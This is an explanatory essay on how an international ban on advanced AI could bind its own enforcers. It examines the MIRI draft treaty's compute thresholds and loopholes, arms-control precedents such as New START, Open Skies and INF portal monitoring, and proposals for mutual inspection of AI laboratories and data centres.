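# Binding the enforcers of an AI ban: mutual inspection, shared keys and hardware limits

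## Who would enforce an AI ban, and how the enforcers could escape it

A ban on advanced AI would be an agreement among states not to build AI beyond some level of capability, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. No such ban is in force. Proposals usually target artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that one built anywhere would endanger everyone.

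A ban would need an enforcer, meaning a state or international body with the power to inspect data centres, license computing work, shut sites down and punish violators. The same powers would put the enforcer in a good position to build what it forbids others to build. An enforcer exemption is any rule, loophole or practical advantage that lets it do so. An enforcer that used one successfully could become the only holder of the technology, because the ban would already have removed its competitors.

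*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) sets out a ban as a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. The treaty is still worth working through because it is specific enough for readers to find its gaps.

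### Why the limits fall on chips and training runs

A developer produces a modern AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters. These are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The largest runs need thousands of AI chips, processors specialised for this arithmetic, working together. The size of a run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run.

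FLOP thresholds limit the computation used to train a model, as a proxy for its capability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* supports them mainly because nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. However, better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computation. Researchers also have a weak grasp of what computation spent after the main training adds, and nobody has settled exactly how to count FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in actual use, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*,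 but President Trump later revoked the order.

Chips are also easier to police than software, because anyone who wants to count the world's new AI chips has to monitor only a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses to fabricate them.

The MIRI draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and wait for approval. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Models that predate the agreement stay legal to use, but further training of them may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. The agreement also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents (measured against Nvidia's H100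 chip) to be kept at a declared site that is open to monitoring. In 2025, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000.

These limits are tight. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and some 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. MIRI estimates that a training run at the legal maximum would cost around a million dollars. It admits that the maximum is a gamble, since nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and it prefers to err low. It also expects the amount of computation that is dangerous to fall over time. One estimate it relies on has the FLOP needed for a given capability falling about threefold each year, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

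The 16-chip threshold follows from the other numbers. Sixteen H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in two years. So hobbyists will not exceed the limit by accident, and cheating with a small hidden cluster would take a long time.

At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about twelve days. The draft lets sites of this size keep operating for permitted work, under supervision. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, the two states the draft puts in charge. The enforcers therefore have a practical advantage even without a loophole in the wording, because they host machines whose legality depends on what runs on them.

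### The Council and its technical body

The highest authority is an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the Director-General of the technical body, and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The Council can act only by consensus, so either country can block a decision.

The Coalition Technical Body handles day-to-day work. Its staff track chips from the factory onward, check how declared sites use them, decide which research is banned, and keep a whitelist of permitted training techniques. Either Council member can veto its decisions. Runs above 10^22 FLOP also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

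Other states would join as parties and accept the same limits but have very little say. They may request inspections, recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and sit in on Council discussions if the Council selects them. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, even if other parties object. Only Washington and Beijing are entitled to receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where AI power already lies and that an agreement controlled by few states can adapt faster. They leave the possibility of more Council members to negotiation.

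The draft is stricter on powerful countries than most arms control in one respect, because its FLOP limits apply to the United States and China exactly as they apply to Belgium. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) emphasizes this, contrasting the plan with nonproliferation schemes that only keep a technology away from terrorists and rogue states. The essay compares the enforcers to rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but it also concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. In a scenario the essay considers plausible, one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to pause. The less convinced power would have much less reason to refrain from building it.

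### Where an exemption could enter the text

Article IV.4 is the most obvious way for the enforcers to escape the ban. It lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for medical systems, driverless cars, safety evaluations and anything else that the Director-General judges to be safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, with no upper limit. Some carve-outs are sensible, since a medical model is not a superintelligence. But "safety evaluation" can be interpreted broadly, and the states with the largest laboratories would have the most use for a broad interpretation. China and the United States can each veto a carve-out that favours the other's laboratories, but this safeguard depends on both wanting to block each other.

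Under Article VII.5, the technical body would vary its checks according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how much it matters to national security. More sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. According to the commentary, militaries and intelligence agencies are the likely beneficiaries. Scher and colleagues insist that someone must still verify that these sites do nothing forbidden, and they admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if parties see them as unfair. Another problem is that a government that meant to cheat would do it in a military facility, where this article allows the lightest inspection.

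Under Article VII.1(d), the verification methods may include a remote off switch in the chips, for the Council to use when it cannot verify compliance. This power formally applies to the United States and China too, but in practice it would work mainly against other countries, because the Council acts by consensus. The United States and China can each block a shutdown of their own chips, and together they can shut down chips in any other country.

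Consensus also lets an accused enforcer block a finding against itself, because the Council decides whether a violation has taken place and no clause removes the suspected member's vote. That member could also delay a challenge inspection of its own territory. The remaining check on a cheating superpower is the other superpower, which can spy on it, veto new permissions and, under Article XII, sabotage or strike a site on credible evidence that someone there is trying to build superintelligence.

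The draft also has a gap outside its carve-outs, because it mainly controls training and leaves people free to run the models they already have. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research substantially by themselves. They warn that once models can automate much of that research, a ban would have to control their use too, by more invasive means. An enforcer with the best existing models and the most chips to run them on would gain most from any delay in adding those controls.

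The paper does address the charge that its plan would enable authoritarianism. It grants that centralising chips, monitoring training and keeping lists of researchers are all open to abuse. But it argues that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. It adds that governments already run wide surveillance, export controls and nuclear secrecy, and that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would limit misuse. This is a good argument for choosing a ban over a race, but it does much less to answer someone who already accepts the ban and asks what would hold the enforcers to it. An enforcer that escaped the ban could also become a handful of people with sole control of a superintelligence, the same outcome the paper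 fears from a company.

### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have tolerated unequal enforcement before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

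Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to others or help them build any. They also promise, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to measure progress.

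All five nuclear-weapon states later accepted some safeguards voluntarily. Under voluntary-offer agreements, each government lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses which of them to visit. The list excludes weapons sites, and the government can remove facilities from it. These agreements give inspectors practice and soften the complaint of double standards. Inspectors cannot use them to verify that a state has stopped making weapons, and the agreements were not designed for that purpose.

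Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel also armed themselves outside the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

The main rule in the MIRI draft agreement avoids this division, since nobody may train above the limit, but its inspections come closer to it. Lighter checks at military data centres have the same weakness as a voluntary list of civilian reactors: the sites of most concern get the least scrutiny. The stakes of an exemption are also different. An enforcer that broke an AI ban could gain a capability nobody else had, whereas a nuclear-weapon state that broke its word in 1975 would have added warheads to an arsenal that its rivals could already match.

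### Four failures to guard against

An enforcer might cheat in secret. It would keep its seat on the Council and sign its declarations while training a forbidden model at an undeclared site, or at a declared one with weak inspection. The others would keep obeying the ban because they would not know it had been broken.

An enforcing state might instead leave the agreement openly. Article XV lets a party withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Its drafters acknowledge, with North Korea in mind, that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. It is even harder to imagine using the clause against the United States or China, because the departing state would be one of the two meant to enforce it. Better detection would not help, since the withdrawal would not be secret.

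The enforcers might also collude on a joint project while holding everyone else to the ban. Every veto in the draft assumes that the two members distrust each other. Collusion is plausible, though. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Coalition* hoped that the United States and China would keep advanced AI from everyone further behind, as Washington and Moscow had done with nuclear weapons, and share the benefits with their allies.

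A government, company or faction could also capture the authority's own staff by bribing or threatening inspectors, or by placing loyal people among them. The Director-General is the obvious target, because that office deems activities safe under Article IV.4 and, in an emergency, can immediately change the FLOP limits for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. The draft guards against capture with a four-year term, renewable once, recall by the Council and protection for whistleblowers. But recall needs consensus, so an enforcer that had captured the Director-General could block the recall. The other enforcer could still veto the Director-General's decisions if it noticed in time.

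A check on enforcers can work in three ways. First, it can reveal a violation, as inspection does, though its value depends on the response that follows. Second, it can require consent beforehand, so that an enforcer cannot start a large run or change a rule without someone else's signature. The main proposal of this kind is to have separate key-holders for restricted chips, which fails if enough of them conspire. Third, it can physically prevent the violation through limits built into the chips, so that no official can grant an exception. Such limits would bind even governments that had agreed to cheat together, as long as they could not rewrite the chips' rules or get inside the casing.

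## How New START and Open Skies let rival powers inspect each other

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never forced the strongest states to admit inspectors, but the United States and Russia later agreed to mutual inspection, in which each party must admit the other's inspectors on the same terms. Under New START, Russian and American officers counted warheads at each other's missile bases. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, Russian and American crews photographed each other's territory from the air.

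New START and Open Skies are good evidence that great powers will sometimes agree to inspect each other, so they are worth studying for anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to do the same under an AI ban. But inspectors under these treaties had an easier job than inspectors under an AI ban would have, because most of what they checked was large, slow-moving hardware at sites its owner had already declared.

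### One inspection under New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026. The U.S. State Department lists three limits for each country: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launched from silos or trucks on land, and ballistic missiles launched from submarines.

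Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, kept this information in an extensive database, and used inspections to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). They updated the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The March 2012 update listed 1,737 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,492 for Russia, by the U.S. State Department's account. The American figure was above the treaty's limit, but neither country had to meet the limits until February 2018.

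Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a code like a car's serial number. The database listed the identifiers at each base, and each country had to notify the other when it moved a weapon between bases. Inspectors could check the code on a missile against the database. This made it much harder for a country to show the same missile at two bases, or to hide an undeclared missile among the declared ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the United States to learn the deployment and maintenance routine of every Russian missile and bomber over time, according to a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

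A country had to give at least 32 hours' notice that it was sending an inspection team. The team did not have to name the base until it had landed, and from then on the host could not move missiles away from that base. In August 2011 ten Russian inspectors visited Minot in North Dakota, home of the 91st Missile Wing and its Minuteman III missiles. The base had 24 hours' notice and was still recovering from a flood, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*.

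At a missile base, inspectors picked one ICBM and counted the warheads on it. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) to hide the warheads' design, as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. If the host claimed that an object on the missile was not a warhead, inspectors could hold a neutron detector to it, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons.

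The two governments had argued over what inspectors could carry, and the treaty's annex on inspections, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative has published, lists it in detail. Each team could bring equipment including two 30-metre measuring tapes, ten flashlights and a hundred tamper-proof seals. The host could examine all of it on arrival and impound anything that seemed capable of more than inspection. Inspectors had to leave their personal electronics with their escorts and could not bring a camera. If they had a question about an object or a building, the host photographed it with its own camera after both sides had agreed on the angle.

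These rules let a country show how many warheads a missile carries while revealing little else. The count was also more accurate than the method it replaced. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it carried. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, that treaty's counting rules put the United States at over 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon said it had fewer than 2,200.

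### How much cheating eighteen inspections could catch

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. The first START treaty had allowed 28 inspections of nine different types, but a Type One inspection combined several of the older ones.

The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each country made all eighteen inspections it was allowed in 2011. They also exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For example, each had to notify the other whenever one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

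Some checks fell outside the quota. Each country had to exhibit new or converted weapons. Russia showed its RS-24 mobile missile, and the United States showed the B-1B bomber to prove that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year.

Inspectors saw only a small sample of the missiles, so the inspections were valuable mostly as a deterrent. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the negotiations, made this argument to the Senate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. He said each side would know that the other had a significant capability to find discrepancies between the declarations and the facts.

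This deterrent is stronger against larger violations. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and American inspectors picked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, the chance that all ten picks would miss would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 65% chance of finding an overloaded missile in the first year and 88% within two years. If Russia had overloaded only one missile out of 300, the chance of finding it in the first year would be about 3%.

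An inspection scheme that reliably finds large-scale cheating but usually misses one-off cheating is good enough for nuclear weapons, since a violation large enough to matter would probably be found. It would work badly for an AI ban, because a single forbidden training run could matter.

New START also did not let either country demand entry to a site the other had not declared. Each had to monitor the rest of the other's territory with satellites and other national technical means (a state's own sensors and intelligence). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes these as the source of most of the information the two countries need, while inspections confirm what the countries tell each other. New START therefore banned interference with the other side's satellites and most concealment from them, though the U.S. State Department notes an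 exception for existing cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases. This approach works for silos, submarines and bomber bases because they are big and take years to build. Satellites can also detect a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that was due to meet at least twice a year. Much of its work was routine, such as settling what to do when a host impounded equipment or wanted to redraw the boundary of an inspection site to exclude part of it. The commission could not overrule either country, and no third party could decide who was right. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft agreement has the same weakness. The weakness was tolerable under New START because a country that lost patience could still rely on its own nuclear arsenal.

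### Open Skies and the states without satellites

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, seeing it as a licence to spy. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 parties, which had flown more than 1,500 observation flights by 2020. The United States withdrew that year, and Russia left a year later.

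Every party has a passive quota, which is the number of flights it must accept over its territory each year, and an active quota, which is the number it may make over others. Its active quota cannot exceed its passive quota. *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the treaty text published by Global Affairs Canada, sets a passive quota of 42 for the United States. Russia and Belarus, which count as one party for this purpose, also have 42. Britain, France and Germany have 12 each, and Portugal has 2.

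Open Skies also bars any party from making more than half of the flights that another must accept each year, so a powerful state can't use up a small one's quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Spain has a quota of four, so no single party can fly over it more than twice a year.

Under Open Skies, rivals with the same rights did not always get the same number of flights over each other. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which together received only four over the United States. Russia and Belarus had the right to ask for as many as the United States had, but they spread their flights over eleven NATO parties.

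The observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. It hands over its flight plan only after reaching the airfield, and takes off at least 24 hours later. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but no change may put any point of its territory off limits, including military zones closed to ordinary air traffic. The host can warn of a hazard in such a zone and suggest a different altitude, route or time, but it must still let the observers see the area. If it prohibits a flight, it must explain why in writing to every party within seven days.

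The Open Skies Treaty limits the resolution of the sensors on observation aircraft. Photographic and video cameras may have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one, but analysts can still tell a tank from a truck. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Every sensor must be a type that all parties can buy, and the aircraft may not collect radio signals.

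Every party may send experts to the certification of a new aircraft and its sensors to confirm that they stay within these limits. The host inspects the aircraft again before each flight. Shutters cover the sensors on the way to and from the observation area, and the crew can open them only from outside the aircraft, so nobody can take extra pictures on the way in.

Two flight monitors and an interpreter from the host country also fly on board, along with another monitor for each sensor control station. The host can instead require the observers to use the host's aircraft, in which case the observers send representatives to watch its crew. The crew may not transmit images during the flight. After landing, both sides watch the film being sealed in containers, and the state that does not develop it can send two officials to watch the processing.

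After an Open Skies flight, the host receives its own copy of the images, and every other party can request one from the observing state. This access mattered most to countries without spy satellites. The United States gained fairly little new information because it could already photograph Russian bases from orbit, often in more detail than the treaty allowed. The first distribution of flights gave Norway, which had no such satellites, two a year over Russia and Belarus, and it could also request the images from everyone else's flights. A state without a suitable aircraft could borrow one from another party or use the host's.

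The images were also easier to use in public than satellite pictures, which governments tend to keep secret to hide what their satellites can do. A host would have trouble dismissing an Open Skies photograph as a fake, because its own monitors had been on the plane and the host had a copy.

Such a right would matter under an AI ban if the two main enforcers decided to cheat together. Under Open Skies, great powers accepted a more generous rule than the one in the MIRI draft agreement, since Portugal may see the same pictures as the United States. The rule gives smaller states their own evidence but no power to act on it. Aerial photographs would also be of limited use, since they show a data centre's roof, cooling equipment and power lines but not what happens inside. Outsiders need some form of access to the data centre to learn that.

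### Permanent monitors at missile factories

The most intrusive precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which predates both New START and Open Skies. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each country keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. No earlier arms control agreement had put either country's weapons factories under round-the-clock inspection, according to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

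The reason was that the United States worried the Soviet Union would ship banned missiles from Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people, in the canisters of legal ones. The factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the legal SS-25. The two missiles looked much alike, had nearly the same first stage, and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. One of the few differences was the second stage, which measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

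The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution, which was to station American inspectors outside the Soviet factory but never let them enter it. The first 24 arrived in July 1988. Inspectors had the right to watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock for up to 13 years. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and scan the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and have the Soviets open its canister so they could look inside.

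On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States had no lookalike missiles, so the Soviet Union had much less to find there, but the treaty required an American site anyway for reciprocity. The American government accepted foreign inspectors at a private plant largely because it wanted its own inspectors at Votkinsk.

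Reciprocity also shaped daily life at both sites. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked their American guests how the Soviet team at Magna was getting on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts that some early disagreements over procedures and housing took more than a year to settle, and that the American government tried to resolve them by following the treaty text and treating both teams alike. Each country could expect that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own would be obstructed in the same way, so both had a reason to cooperate even though no higher authority could make them.

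The inspections ran for almost the full 13 years and ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The first START treaty also had gate monitoring, at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, but New START did not include it.

Monitors at the gate could do their job without seeing inside the factory because finished missiles had to leave through the gate and were too big to disguise. This approach would work fairly well for AI chips leaving a chip factory, but not for AI models. A trained model is a file, so it can leave a data centre through a network cable or on a pocket-sized drive, and it can also be used without leaving at all.

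### How many inspections are enough

In the test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections each would allow. A ban on all nuclear tests had to cover underground ones, and seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to be sure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven, after earlier asking for as many as twenty.

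Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that the figures of three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not findings from seismology. Soviet leaders saw every visit as a chance to spy, while American leaders had to persuade a sceptical Senate that the Soviet Union could not cheat.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that seismometers leave a hundred tremors unexplained each year and that inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three visits have a 3% chance of finding it and seven have a 7% chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 14% with three visits and 31% with seven. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious tremors first. But neither three nor seven visits would make detection close to certain, and the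 calculation doesn't show whether a 31% chance of exposure is enough to deter a rival government.

Technical arguments could also serve political ends. A country might muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice, because it depended on the geology and on whether the country could dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents of a test ban assumed that it would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheater stood to lose if caught. Daley, who takes this history from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, expects the same fight over AI, where opponents of an agreement could present each new way to hide a training run as proof that no verification can work.

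In 1963 the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, as well as the number of visits. That August they settled for a partial ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Underground testing, the only kind that required inspectors, stayed legal, and both countries continued it for decades.

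Better science did eventually help. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing detection methods, many of which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later adopted. Daley thinks an AI agreement would need similar joint testing, done much faster, before governments commit to positions. Governments would still have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it, and how quickly. Speed mattered less in the test-ban talks, because the other side would still have had time to respond if inspectors confirmed a secret explosion weeks afterwards. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run after it has finished may be too late, since the developer could already have copied the model.

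## The case for mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres

Supporters of mutual inspection think the United States and China could start checking each other's AI work now, with people and records that already exist. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the boldest version of this case. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies and follow the research as it happens. The proposal is meant for a slowdown that limits how fast companies may improve their models, but the method would also suit a ban.

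### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Inspectors would have physical access to a company's offices and data centres, and read-only access to its internal messages, work logs, code and the data that shows what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers compares this to what a company's chief information security officer can see, without an operator's powers. Inspectors could look at everything but could not alter code or start a job, which protects the host from sabotage by a foreign inspector.

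According to AI Frontiers, companies already collect most of what the inspectors would need. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they log every experiment to track computing costs. Nobody could read all of this, so inspectors would use AI systems, either the company's own or ones the inspectors trusted, to search the records and flag anything suspicious. The inspectors could then ask the engineer responsible about it in person.

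This would let inspectors enforce more detailed rules than a limit on FLOP. To stop a company from using AI to design better AI, they could first check whether the jobs that use the most computation are research into new capabilities. They could also monitor how long AI agents work without supervision and make sure that no model can start a training run by itself. Such checks would fill a gap in the MIRI draft agreement concerning the use of existing models.

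Sceptics reply that governments would refuse any monitoring that exposes their companies' secrets, so an agreement would have to wait for devices that verify what chips do without revealing anything else. Such devices are not yet secure, because a government that holds the chips could extract their cryptographic keys or use a laser to flip bits in them. AI Frontiers agrees that the devices are not ready but argues that they are unnecessary, because AI companies already leak constantly. Staff change jobs and publish their work, and spies or hackers can take much of the rest. Admitting a rival's inspectors would therefore reveal little that the rival could not steal anyway.

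Inspectors on site could miss a forbidden training run, because the company being inspected writes the logs and, with its government's help, could keep some of its work out of them. AI Frontiers is too confident in calling such runs "largely trivial" to spot, since nobody has tested whole-lab inspection against a host determined to cheat. Inspectors therefore need to compare the logs with evidence that is harder to fake, starting with the chips.

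### The Oxford scheme of devices and a shared data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more pessimistic about secrecy. It assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that. It also assumes that developers will learn to split a large training run across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need checking as well as large ones.

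In one of their schemes, states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in their data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run computations that keep each side's information private. The devices could, for example, record evidence of what the chips had done, and the shared centre could check it against the rules and release only the verdict. A Chinese inspector would learn that an American site had obeyed the limit without seeing the model trained there. Neither government would have to trust a computer that the other had built and checked alone.

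Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers argues that they can do it now. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access, since AI Frontiers assumes that the host will let inspectors see almost everything and Harack and colleagues assume that it won't. A government might well grant that much access to its commercial laboratories but only limited access to its military computers. States could also start with human inspection and adopt better tools later, since AI Frontiers expects inspection to give them years to develop those tools.

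### Inspecting an enforcer's data centre step by step

If Chinese inspectors wanted to check an American data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, Articles V and VII of the MIRI draft agreement would supply most of the procedure. The same procedure would apply to American inspectors in China.

Scher and colleagues would first give each party 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold and declare them in a register sent to the technical body. The register would list each site's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each party would have to update the register at least every 90 days and keep its chips at few enough sites for inspectors to monitor them all.

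Inspectors would then check that the chips are there by comparing the serial numbers on site with the register and the manufacturers' records. The draft leaves few excuses for a missing chip, because a party must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged for someone to certify its destruction.

A random sample is enough to catch a large diversion. If an operator had removed 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who tried to locate 300 chips chosen at random from the original 100,000 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of detection, but 100 chips would need almost four months to reach the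 limit.

Inspectors can then measure power and heat to see how hard the chips are working. They can learn more from network traffic, because with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model). The technical body could therefore make the operator use slow cables, so that the chips could answer users' questions but not train a large model. Inspectors can check a cable without reading the data that passes through it. A training method that needed less communication would undermine this test, which is partly why the draft restricts research into such methods.

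The operator must also declare the jobs it has run, and the technical body can rerun some of them. For a training job, inspectors could take the declared code, data and starting model, repeat part of the computation on a machine they trust, and see whether the results match. A match shows that the declared job could have produced the declared model, but not that the site did nothing else. Inspectors therefore have to check that the declared jobs account for all of the chips' working time. If 10% of this site's capacity is unaccounted for, it could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours.

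When the technical body cannot rule out forbidden work, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the operator. But the United States might be able to use its Council veto to block an order to shut down its own site.

Finally, inspectors can talk to the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out. The paper suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an employee would be unlikely to expose a secret government project with a government official in the room.

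Whistleblowers need a private channel and a reason to use it. Scher would model the reward on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He adds that offering the whistleblower's family asylum might help. This would matter most to someone whose own government was cheating.

### Occasional visits or permanent inspectors

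Mutual inspection works much better if the inspectors stay on site. Suppose each country has 200 declared sites and receives 18 random visits a year, the quota under New START. If the visits go to 18 different sites, any given site has an 18/200, or 9%, chance of a visit that year. Its chance of going five years without a visit is 0.91^5, or about 62%.

Even these figures overstate how likely visits are to catch a training run, because a run can be short. A site with 100,000 H100s needs twelve days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the chance that a random visit falls within that time is roughly 9% × 12/365, or 0.3%. Inspectors who came later would have to rely on logs and other traces, which the operator would have had time to clean up.

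The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous verification at declared sites. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Two inspectors at a data centre could not watch 100,000 chips themselves, but they could make sure that the meters, cameras and seals kept working. The operator would then never have an unobserved week in which to swap chips or rewire the network. A resident team would almost certainly be present during a forbidden run, but whether they noticed it would depend on how well the host had disguised it.

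### The sites and the research that nobody declares

Random visits and resident inspectors cover only registered sites, so the secret 201st data centre in the illustration would not be inspected. AI Frontiers proposes that chip makers hand over their production and sales records so that inspectors can compare the total with the number of chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would then help inspectors locate any missing chips.

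Mutual inspection should work for the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s might therefore escape detection and exceed the training limit in under twelve days.

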